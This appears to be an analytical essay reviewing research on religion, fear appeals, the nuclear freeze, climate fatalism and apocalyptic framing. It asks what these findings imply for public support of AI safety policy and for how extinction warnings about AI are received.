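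Interviews cannot measure how common each motive is, and people are not always right about their own reasons. Someone who discounts the distant future would probably not say so, and might talk about stewardship instead. Still, other evidence supports the idea that group norms matter. In *Research shows that a majority of Christian religious leaders accept the reality*, Syropoulos and Sparkman report a survey of 1,600 American religious leaders. Nearly 90% of the Christian leaders believed humans were driving climate change, but most had never mentioned it to their congregations. When churchgoers learned how widespread this belief was, they reported taking steps to reduce climate change. Learning what their leaders think would not change when they expect Christ to return, so group norms explain this shift more easily than time horizons do.

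Veldman told Grist that Pew's finding about party fits more than a decade of research. But embattlement and party are hard to separate, because a person who feels that secular society is hostile to their faith may become a Republican for that reason and then adopt the party's view of climate change.

### Belief that God is in control

A person can believe that God controls the future without expecting the world to end soon. In Pew's survey, 29% of evangelicals said climate change was not a serious problem because God is in control of the climate, 34% said there were much bigger problems, and 15% said climate change was not happening.

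The causal evidence is better for belief that God controls the Earth's future than for end-times belief. In *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat*, Kane and Perry (2024) analysed a survey of 5,321 Americans. People who agreed that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth" were less concerned about climate change, even with controls for religion and politics. Kane and Perry then ran a preregistered experiment with 3,333 people. Some read a fictitious article reporting that religious scholars agreed that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. Others read a nearly identical article that put humanity in control, and a third group read nothing.

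In *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, Kane and Perry report that people who read that God controls the future were less likely than those who read that humans do to see climate change as a major problem or to think it required new policies. They were also less likely to take the small step of requesting climate information from a government agency. The article about human control had the stronger influence, so much of the difference came from people becoming more concerned after reading it. The experiment changed beliefs about who controls the future, not about when the world will end, so it does not confirm Barker and Bearce's mechanism.

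Belief in a controlling God may also weaken the link between seeing a problem and acting on it. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which people's beliefs about climate change predicted their intention to behave in environmentally friendly ways, but less strongly the more controlling they thought God was. Convincing such people that a threat is real might therefore change their behaviour less than it would other people's.

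### What might carry over to AI

Two recent surveys asked American Christians about AI, but mainly about its effect on their faith. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a September 2025 online survey of 1,200 Protestants who attended services at least monthly. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity*, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* reports a survey by the research company Barna, in which 94% of Protestant pastors were concerned that AI could misinterpret Scripture, compared with 83% of practising Christians and 74% of American adults. Neither result shows whether evangelicals are more or less worried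 than others about AI killing people, or whether they want the government to regulate it.

We have to infer the rest from the evidence on climate. The support model implies that time horizons should matter less for AI if the harm is likely to come soon. Someone who expects Christ to return in thirty years still has reason to want a rule that prevents an AI system from disabling hospitals in five years.

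The effect of end-times belief on support for preventing human extinction may depend on whose lives people consider. For believers who think mainly about themselves and their families, a catastrophe in five years would take away most of the time they expect to have on earth. Believers who also consider the generations who would otherwise live over the next thousand years see much less to save than non-believers do. Expecting the end times soon might therefore have little effect on support for preventing near-term accidents, but more effect when campaigners appeal to humanity's long-term future.

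Belief in divine control could reduce concern about AI however soon the danger is. A person who is sure that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth has a reason to dismiss a warning of extinction. Consistent with this, Billet and colleagues found that belief in divine causation was associated with less support for extreme action. But someone who trusts God to prevent extinction might still believe that God allows wars, fraud and unemployment, and support rules to prevent AI from making them worse.

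End-times belief may also affect which remedies people accept. In an interview quoted in Christian Today's *Apocalypse Soon*, the historian Matthew Avery Sutton argues that apocalyptic theology made radical evangelicals suspicious of government from the late nineteenth century. They expected all nations to hand over power to a totalitarian leader, the Antichrist, in the last days. Someone who still expects this might accept national safety tests for AI but oppose a treaty that gave an international agency control over the technology. Survey researchers could easily mistake this objection to international control for indifference to the danger.

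If party and group membership explain most of the religious gap on climate, any religious gap on AI will depend largely on whether the same divisions form around it. Evangelicals have had decades to learn that their political allies are sceptical about climate change. If Republicans and Democrats do not divide over AI in the same way, evangelicals' views on it may differ little from those of other Americans, even though the two groups hold very different beliefs about the end of the world.

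## Fear messages and the belief that action works

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation. Most of these messages have been about smoking, disease and road safety. The experiments give better evidence about cause than surveys of believers do, because researchers randomly assign who receives the warning.

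### The extended parallel process model

The most influential account of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It has four steps:

1. People appraise the threat: how severe it is, and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and appraise their efficacy: whether the recommended response would work, and whether they could carry it out.
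3. If efficacy seems high, they control the danger by doing what the message recommends.
4. If efficacy seems low, they control the fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the threat or turn against the messenger.

Suppose a campaign group sends out this message: "Companies are racing to build AI that nobody will be able to control. Within ten years it could kill everyone, including your children." A reader who thinks of AI as a tool for writing emails dismisses the warning, while one who finds it credible becomes afraid and looks for a way to relieve the fear.

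In one version, the message then describes a bill that would make companies pass an independent safety test before they train a more powerful system. It explains that inspectors could enforce the rule because training needs enormous data centres, and that the bill is a few votes short of passing. It ends with the phone number of the reader's representative, and the model predicts that someone who reads this version will call.

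In another version, the message adds only that the companies are too rich to stop and that foreign rivals would carry on anyway. This reader is just as frightened but sees no way to reduce the danger, so they try to reduce their fear instead. They may decide that the group is after donations, or close the page. They may tell a pollster the next day that the risk from AI is low, and the pollster could not tell them apart from someone who never believed the warning.

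Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) explain in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that when a message leaves out efficacy, people rely on their earlier beliefs and experience. A fatalist about AI would then try to control the fear, while a pessimist who thinks regulation works would try to control the danger.

### What the experiments found

Meta-analyses of fear appeals, which combine the results of many experiments, report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A positive d means that the group that saw the more frightening message moved further towards its recommendation.

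In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) concluded that strong fear combined with high efficacy changes behaviour most, and that strong fear combined with low efficacy makes people most defensive. Both results fit the model. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) analysed a much larger collection of 248 samples and 27,372 people. Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, but it reuses more than half of the 2015 collection, so it is not an independent check.

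| Fear messages | Source | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.29 |
| With an efficacy statement | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 |
| Without an efficacy statement | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.21 |
| On the environment or society | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.24 |
| All | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.31 |
| Stating that the recommended action works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.35 |
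| Not mentioning whether it works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.18 |
| On the environment or society | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.06 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be closer to its recommendation about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish the strong prediction that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire from the weak prediction that they merely work less well. The results support the weak prediction. They found no type of message, recommendation or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, although fear appeals did backfire in some individual experiments. In a small study of messages about bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, the effect was 1.40 when the message said that getting help would be easy and −0.60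 when it said that getting help would be hard, but each figure is based on only 22 people.

The 0.43 and 0.21 figures come from different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways. Better evidence comes from 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within the same experiment. Bigsby and Albarracín found that frightening messages with positive efficacy information outperformed those without it by 0.79, far more than the average effect of fear itself. Some of the messages without positive efficacy information cast doubt on the recommended action, which may have widened the gap.

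The evidence is less clear on which kind of efficacy matters. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people the response works (response efficacy) helps, but that telling them they can carry it out (self-efficacy) has no detectable added effect. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review by critics of fear appeals, concluded instead that self-efficacy is especially important. Only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so there is little evidence for either conclusion.

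In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.24). If the same is true of messages about AI, a campaigner might gain little by warning of extinction rather than serious accidents.

### From health advice to policy

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health, and their estimate for environmental and social topics is close to zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues' higher figure of 0.24 may be a better guide to policy support because it covers attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour. But it is based on only 13 samples, and its 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.45.

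The finding that fear messages work even without an efficacy statement may depend on what audiences already know. Nearly everyone has heard that people can quit smoking and that vaccines prevent disease, so a health message can leave this out. Few people have any idea what would make AI safer, so omitting remedies could do more harm in a warning about AI than in one about tetanus. Messages that cast doubt on the recommended action still had a positive average effect in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis (0.23, from 17 comparisons). But a typical message was that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom, which is much milder than saying that nothing can be done.

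Most experiments also measured the effect straight away. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, participants in 194 samples answered on the same day, and those in only 27 answered more than two weeks later. Well over half of the samples were university students. There is even less evidence on actual behaviour. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which Bigsby and Albarracín cite, found no significant effect on behaviour in eight studies. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the one study that measured vaccination itself found no difference.

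The biggest difference from quitting smoking is that nobody can pass a law alone. Political action depends on collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can succeed. Someone may be sure that a licensing law would make AI safer and be able to phone their representative, yet see no point because they expect too few others to call. Hardly any fear-appeal experiments test collective efficacy.

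Collective efficacy probably matters more for activism than for opinion. Telling a pollster that you support a law takes almost no effort, and you only need to think the law is a good idea. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and found this gap between opinion and action. Americans thought a nuclear war would kill them, and 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but most never signed a petition, wrote to a politician or joined a group. Fiske notes that they had little sense that their actions would have consequences, but also that most people rarely do anything political beyond voting.

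Fiske also describes a survey that sorted people by their outlook on nuclear war. One group, the "altruistic fatalists", thought war was quite possible and nobody could prevent it, and they reported little anxiety. Those who favoured disarmament worried most. The model would predict this if the fatalists had learned to control their fear, but people who are already calm may also find fatalism easier to accept.

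### Terror management theory

Some critics of extinction warnings rely instead on terror management theory, which is about death rather than efficacy. According to the theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, which people manage by holding on to their self-esteem and their cultural worldview. Reminders of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly. In the classic experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral. Everyone then rates the writers of two essays, one that praises the participants' country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic writer more.

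Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off these defences, so most people are likely to dismiss it. They also give two reasons for avoiding such messages that don't depend on the theory: people underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to abstract dangers.

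Hundreds of published experiments had seemed to support terror management theory, with an average effect of about 0.8. Then Klein, Cook and colleagues, in *Many Labs 4*, repeated one of the classic studies in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. They meant to test whether a replication works better when the original researchers help design it, but couldn't because the effect did not appear with or without that help. The overall estimate was 0.07 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.17). *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States.

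Defenders of the theory replied that some of the 21 laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and that excluding those laboratories changed the result. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) reran the analysis under many combinations of assumptions, including different rules about which laboratories to count, and most versions gave evidence against the effect. A psychologist who has argued with the theory's supporters for three decades suspects that something went wrong in the large replication, and his own laboratory has found the effect more than a dozen times. His results deserve some weight, but one laboratory's successes are weaker evidence than a preregistered test in 21 laboratories.

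Part of the theory has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife and colleagues (2025) found that imagining one's own death brought other thoughts of death to mind among 3,447 people in 11 countries. The effect was stronger immediately than after a delay. The study did not test whether such thoughts make people defend their worldview.

For terror management theory to show that extinction warnings must fail, three claims would have to be true. The warnings must make people think about their own death, those thoughts must make people defensive, and people must defend themselves by rejecting the warning. The first claim is plausible, but the finding behind the second failed to replicate. The third doesn't follow even if the theory is true, because people have different worldviews. Someone who already distrusts technology companies could defend their worldview by demanding tougher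 regulation.

Fear-appeal research tests this more directly, since 89 of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection saw messages that mentioned death. When measured on the day people saw them, these messages had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues do not count this as a difference because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap, but that is a strict test, so mentioning death may well weaken a message somewhat. The messages still worked on average, so terror management theory gives little reason to think that warnings of extinction are bound to fail. Experiments with actual AI messages are a much better guide to whether such warnings work.

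### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, between 80 and 100 million people watched *The Day After* on the American network ABC. The film depicts a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how supporters of nuclear deterrence feared the film would cause mass panic, while campaigners for disarmament hoped it would win large numbers of people to their cause. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it would leave people feeling hopeless and did not address how to prevent a war. In Witte's terms, he was describing a message with high threat and low efficacy. Steyaert (1985) predicted on similar grounds that viewers would become less willing to act.

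Neither the panic nor the conversion happened. *Before and after The Day After* (Adams, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views on nuclear weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. The study also examined messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Unexpectedly, President Reagan gained support, although the film seemed to challenge his policy.

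Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, also asked about feelings and intentions, and found much larger changes. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt more passive about nuclear war, gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one and had less faith in their own political influence. Yet people, especially viewers, were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities.

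This fits poorly with Witte's model, which predicts that people who become more afraid and less confident will turn away from the problem. People may have come to see so much more at stake that it outweighed their loss of confidence, as the simple model of support allows. Or they may have lost confidence in their own influence but not in what a movement could achieve. They may also not have acted on their intentions, since Adams and colleagues saw no surge of activism.

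The film's effect is hard to isolate. Many of the changes occurred among people who had not watched it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity and controversy around it. Other events could also have contributed, such as the upcoming deployment of new US missiles in West Germany.

Trippenbach and colleagues regard the film as a success but say it does not undermine their argument about AI, because nuclear destruction was not abstract to viewers in 1983. Those viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. This point about familiarity is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with terror management theory. If reminders of death make people dismiss a warning, memories of the war should have made viewers more likely to dismiss the film.

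### The nuclear freeze

The antinuclear movement of the early 1980s combined fear with a concrete demand that both superpowers freeze their nuclear arsenals at their current size. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. By 1982, as many as eight in ten supported a freeze in some polls, and that June hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. The sense that war was imminent also peaked that year, according to Powell's University of Chicago thesis. In Witte's model, this combination of fear and a simple remedy favours action.

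But fear probably did not create the support for a nuclear freeze. Fiske reports that large majorities had favoured a mutual freeze since 1945, in calm years as well as tense ones. Fear better explains why people marched than why they favoured a freeze in polls. Support also depended on the terms, since Americans did not favour a freeze by their own country alone.

*The Day After* offered viewers no way to help prevent a nuclear war, so when it came out, campaigners organised viewing parties and discussion groups, and advertised local telephone numbers that people could call to find out how to help. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze movement was the same after the broadcast as before. Support was already so high that there were few people left to persuade.

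The government also offered a remedy. Straight after ABC showed the nuclear war film The Day After, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on the network and said that avoiding nuclear war was the whole purpose of American policy. Reagan said something similar two days later, and one poll found more support for his nuclear policies among people who had seen the film. Overpeck describes two families who watched it, one that favoured a freeze and one that favoured deterrence, and each became more convinced of its existing view. A warning about AI could divide its audience in the same way. Some people might conclude that governments should halt the technology, and others that their own country should build it first.

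## The belief that it is too late to stop climate change

Climate fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will stop climate change. Some fatalists have religious reasons, such as the belief that God controls the climate. Others have secular reasons, such as the belief that the planet has already warmed too much or that melting ice and permafrost will now keep the warming going. Secular fatalism is probably more similar to fatalism about AI, because most people who expect an AI catastrophe presumably got the idea from scientists, campaigners and the news.

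### What people mean by "too late"

Someone who says it is too late to stop climate change may hold any of three beliefs:

- serious harm is certain, because past emissions have made some of it unavoidable;
- nothing can reduce the harm;
- people could reduce the harm, but governments, companies or other countries will not do what it takes.

Fatalism about climate change is the belief that nothing can reduce the harm. This is wrong, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that people avoid emitting slightly reduces warming. Someone can think serious harm is certain without being a fatalist. They may be right, and they still have good reason to prefer two degrees of warming to three. Someone who expects others to do nothing is pessimistic about politics, which is also different from fatalism.

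Americans who doubt that global warming can be reduced mostly cite other people's behavior. In April 2013, Marlon and colleagues (2019) asked people who accepted that global warming was happening to say in their own words what made them doubtful. Of the 469 who answered, 25% said that people did not care enough or had other priorities, 18% blamed greed or money, 10% blamed politics and 6% blamed a lack of international cooperation. Another 10% said that nature or God was in control, and only 6% said it was too late.

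Surveys that ask people whether they agree with a statement can produce much higher figures. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% said climate change made them think humanity was doomed. People who are pessimistic but not fatalistic could also agree with that statement.

Support for climate policy suggests that most people are not fatalists. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 59,440 people in 63 countries, collected between July 2022 and July 2023. Support for nine policies, including carbon taxes and better public transport, averaged 72 out of 100. Most participants came from online panels, so this is not a precise measure of world opinion. But support would probably be much lower if most people thought such policies were useless.

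### Fatalism and support for policy

Mayer and Smith (2019) analysed two cross-national surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who thought climate change was dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. People who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either. Fatalism also altered the link between perceived danger and action, which fits the idea that fatalism can keep even worried people from acting.

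In December 2013, Marlon and colleagues asked 1,310 Americans how much they agreed with a list of statements, and sorted the answers into four types of hope and doubt. The table shows how strongly each type predicted support for climate policies and willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition, when the other types were held constant. A figure of 0.20 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that type scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

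| Type of belief | Example | Policy support | Political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late | −0.25 | −0.29 |

People who doubted that others would act ("constructive doubt") were slightly more supportive of policy, while those who doubted that anything could be done were less supportive. People who had both constructive hope and constructive doubt were more willing to take political action than the separate figures for hope and doubt would predict.

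The result for fatalistic doubt probably overstates the effect of despair. One of the four statements on that scale was that humans can't affect global warming because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Someone who thinks the warming is natural would agree with this, and would oppose limits on emissions because they consider emissions harmless. The study excluded people who were very sure that global warming was not happening, but not those who accepted that it was happening and denied that humans caused it.

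Opposition to climate policy could also lead people to believe that it is too late. Somebody who doesn't want to pay a carbon tax or give up flying may find it comforting to believe that neither would help. Or politics may explain both the belief and the opposition. In the 2013 answers, conservatives were more likely than liberals to say it was too late, and conservatives have other reasons to oppose climate policy.

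Taking part in politics can change people's beliefs too. Marlon and colleagues describe interviews at a climate march in which some people said they had felt no hope until they saw the crowd. Others still had no hope and were marching out of a sense of duty.

### Climate anxiety and activism

People can be anxious about climate change without being fatalistic. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, cite studies in which greater distress predicted more climate activism, as well as research suggesting that helplessness and isolation are associated with less action.

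These studies do not establish that anxiety causes activism. Worry may push people to join a campaign, but activism could also make people anxious, because activists read a lot about floods and often see votes go against them.

Gradidge and colleagues asked 418 British adults how they were feeling in general, not about the climate. Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. The researchers suggest that dread is an intense form of fear that makes people defensive, as some theories of how people respond to frightening messages predict.

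This is weak evidence. Fear and dread usually rise together, and an analysis that includes both can give them opposite signs by accident. The researchers also tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and one or two of those thirty tests would typically look significant by chance.

### Experiments with alarming messages

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two early studies of how people respond to pictures and other icons of climate change. Alarming images attracted attention but tended to make people feel less able to help. Less threatening images that related to everyday life engaged them better. The studies were about personal engagement, though, and people who feel powerless themselves may want the government to act even more.

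Vlasceanu and colleagues tested policy support directly. They randomly assigned their 59,440 participants to one of 11 short messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One message presented scientific facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style taken from real media. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, then compared liberals and conservatives among 51,224 of the participants. Together, the two analyses show that the effect of the gloomy message depended on the outcome:

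| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No significant rise among liberals or conservatives |
| Support for climate policy | No significant rise among liberals; a fall among conservatives |
| Willingness to share climate information | Up 12.1 percentage points |
| Pages completed in a tree-planting task | Fewer among both liberals and conservatives |

The effect on sharing was large, whereas the best of the 11 messages raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100 and policy support by 2.6. The gloomy message even made people who doubted climate change more willing to share. But the post they agreed to share recommended eating less meat and dairy to cut emissions, so the message had not convinced them that nothing would help.

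Policy support fell among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, below about 65 out of 100. The cut-off is approximate because the researchers estimated initial belief rather than measuring it. The fall among conservatives is consistent with this pattern, but it was small. The message's effects on liberals and conservatives differed by less than two points out of 100.

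In the tree-planting task, participants searched pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who read about enormous harms may have felt that planting a tree was futile. However, the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future also reduced tree planting, although it was not a message of doom and raised policy support more than anything else did.

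*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) tested the same messages on 3,055 of the participants, using a task in which helping took no extra time. People chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes for ten seconds to earn more money for a climate charity. There was some evidence that the gloomy message made them work harder, although it had reduced tree planting. A message that made the effects of climate change feel closer to home had also reduced tree planting, but it clearly increased effort here. The researchers excluded almost half of the people who reached the task, mostly for missing too many choices. Even so, the results make impatience a better explanation than despair for the drop in tree planting.

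In the 60-country analysis, a message about successful collective action, such as the effort to restore the ozone layer, raised policy support among both liberals and conservatives. This is some of the best evidence that collective efficacy affects policy support.

Negative emotions can also raise support for policies. *Emotions and Policy Views*, a draft paper (Algan, Davoine et al., 2025), reports two American experiments in which videos that provoked negative emotions increased support for climate policies, protectionism and restrictions on immigration. Upset viewers may have wanted the government to do something and cared little about which policy it chose.

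Another possibility is that people see doom messages as manipulative. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed with ordinary climate headlines and doom headlines. Some participants had first watched a video warning about emotional manipulation in news headlines. Those who had not seen the video rated the doom headlines as more manipulative than the ordinary ones (4.40 out of 7, compared with 3.31). For each extra point of perceived manipulation, people's intention to reduce their own emissions was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale.

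O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that communicators should reconsider doom messages. But the link between perceived manipulation and lower intentions is only a correlation. Political leaning may explain it, since right-leaning participants found even ordinary climate headlines more manipulative.

The video is a better test of causation because the researchers randomly assigned who watched it. It raised the manipulation rating of doom headlines by almost a point, which should have lowered intentions by about 0.12 if perceived manipulation discouraged people. But intentions averaged 3.32 among people who saw the video and 3.28 among those who did not. Unless the video also motivated people in some other way, seeing the headlines as more manipulative did little to discourage them.

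### The dispute over doomism

Critics use the word "doomism" for claims that a climate catastrophe is inevitable. O'Boyle and colleagues cite two of these critics, the climate scientist Michael Mann and the scholar Diana Stuart, for the argument that promoting doomism can be a tactic to delay climate action. An oil company could benefit as much from a public that has given up as from one that denies the problem.

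Defenders of alarm reply that it gets people to protest. *Hope, Fear and the Extinction Rebellion* (Ettinger, 2019) describes how the group covered its website in skulls and hourglasses, said much more about impacts than solutions, and blocked five London bridges. This example shows that a frightening message and mass action can go together, but not how the message affected people who stayed home, some of whom may have found it off-putting.

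A second reply is that complacency is a bigger obstacle than despair. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) uses the research on hope and doubt to argue that wishful thinking often isn't enough, while some pessimists respond strongly to threats. Other critics of hopeful messages worry that talk of progress makes the switch to clean energy sound inevitable, so people see no need to fight for it.

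Marlon and colleagues' figures partly support this second reply. False hope predicted low policy support as strongly as fatalistic doubt did. But respondents agreed less with the false-hope statements (averaging 2.17 out of 5) than with the fatalistic ones (2.69), so complacency was not clearly the more common problem.

The two sides are often talking about different messages. Extinction Rebellion warned of catastrophe to make people act, whereas Mann objects to telling people that action is useless. Mann also co-authored *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 7,624 Americans. Some participants imagined a bad future that could follow from failing to address climate change, and others imagined a good future that action could bring. In both exercises, people could still affect the outcome, so someone can oppose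 doomism and still warn of a bad future.

### What differs for AI

People can help limit climate change by flying less or insulating the loft. Personal choices like these can do very little about AI risk, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot will hardly affect whether companies train more powerful systems. The findings on household behaviour and tree planting are therefore less relevant to AI risk than the findings on policy support.

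The lack of personal remedies for AI risk could help or hinder campaigners. Sinclair and colleagues note that BP developed the idea of measuring individual carbon footprints, and that too much attention to them may make wider reforms seem less urgent. AI campaigners do not have this distraction, but they also have no small first step to offer people who want to feel they are contributing.

Climate campaigners can cite near-unanimous agreement among climate scientists that humans are causing global warming. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* examines the effect of telling people about this agreement. AI researchers have reached no comparable agreement on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so much of the public may resemble the people with low or moderate belief in climate change, whose policy support fell when they read the gloomy message.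 However, those people may have been reacting to a long political fight over the climate, and AI does not have the same history.

Climate harm increases gradually, so it is never too late to prevent some of it. Some harms from AI, such as fraud, also build up gradually, but human extinction would not. People could still lower the chance of extinction until it became unavoidable, and after it happened there would be nobody left to help. Someone who says today that it is too late to stop AI is therefore usually making a political guess that companies and governments will carry on as they are.

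People who doubted that others would act on climate change were slightly more supportive of climate policy. The same doubt may be more discouraging when it concerns AI. A country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces global warming a little, but halting AI development alone may achieve almost nothing if a single developer elsewhere builds a system that could kill everyone.

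## AI extinction warnings compared with prophecy

Critics often compare warnings that AI could cause human extinction to religious prophecy, although most people who give these warnings do not appeal to God or scripture. The comparison could reduce support for AI safety policy because people who regard a warning as a disguised religious belief may dismiss it, and people who accept it as a prophecy may think nobody can prevent extinction.

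### Geraci's "apocalyptic AI"

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison long before AI risk became a political issue. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism:

- alienation within the present world;
- the desire for a heavenly new world;
- the transformation of human beings, so that they can live there in purified bodies.

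Geraci found the same elements in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They see the human body as the problem, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They predict a Singularity, when machines will rapidly become far more intelligent than humans, after which people will copy their minds into computers and live forever in a virtual world. In the ancient texts, God guarantees that the new world will come, while Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution and the exponential improvement of computers.

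Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes how far these ideas had spread. In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books, and a congressional committee had discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. Geraci attributes the ideas to the West's Jewish and Christian background, in contrast with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions can give robots a place in sacred life without any break in history. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, so the contrast is weak evidence that religion explains the difference. Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, argues that considering race and religion together reveals shortcomings in Geraci's account.

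### Utopia and extinction

Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, but later writers have applied the same pattern to extinction warnings. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) divides end-of-the-world stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the prophecy is that technology will free people from their bodies, but first it takes their jobs and threatens to kill them. Researchers then work out how to give AI human values, and an age of abundance follows. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

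This version combines the beliefs of people who disagree with one another. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone accepts the fourth stage but not the rescue or the utopia. Others express both hope and dread. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2022 that we can cure all human diseases and colonise space. In 2023 he signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Elon Musk's view is harder to classify. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes his remark that humanity increasingly appears to be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

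Lagerkvist and colleagues argue that AI leaders unknowingly imitate the biblical prophets and gain authority by doing so. Their method can't show how common such imitation is, because they searched for material that combined AI with terms such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They also apply the idea very broadly, even to Altman's guess that language models would soon challenge Google's search engine. They accept that this may sound commonplace, but say that what matters is who is speaking. By that standard, almost any forecast from an influential expert is a prophecy. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari denies being a prophet, they reply that the prophet Amos denied it too.

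### Whether the likeness counts against a warning

A warning can resemble a religious story and still be true. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and an accurate warning about a real asteroid would fit the six stages.

The likeness to prophecy could still help explain why people believe a warning about AI. If many people accept the warning because the story is familiar, their agreement is poor evidence that it is true, which is a reason to examine the arguments directly. Geraci does not treat the likeness as a refutation. He thinks the ideas affect public debate whether or not they are plausible.

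Different parts of the same story can also turn out differently. Geraci describes a 2008 special report on the Singularity in an engineering magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, in which nearly all the contributors thought a computer would need at least centuries to equal the human brain. Progress since then has made highly intelligent machines seem much less fanciful, while copying a mind into a computer remains speculative. Both predictions fit the religious pattern, so the pattern did not help to tell them apart.

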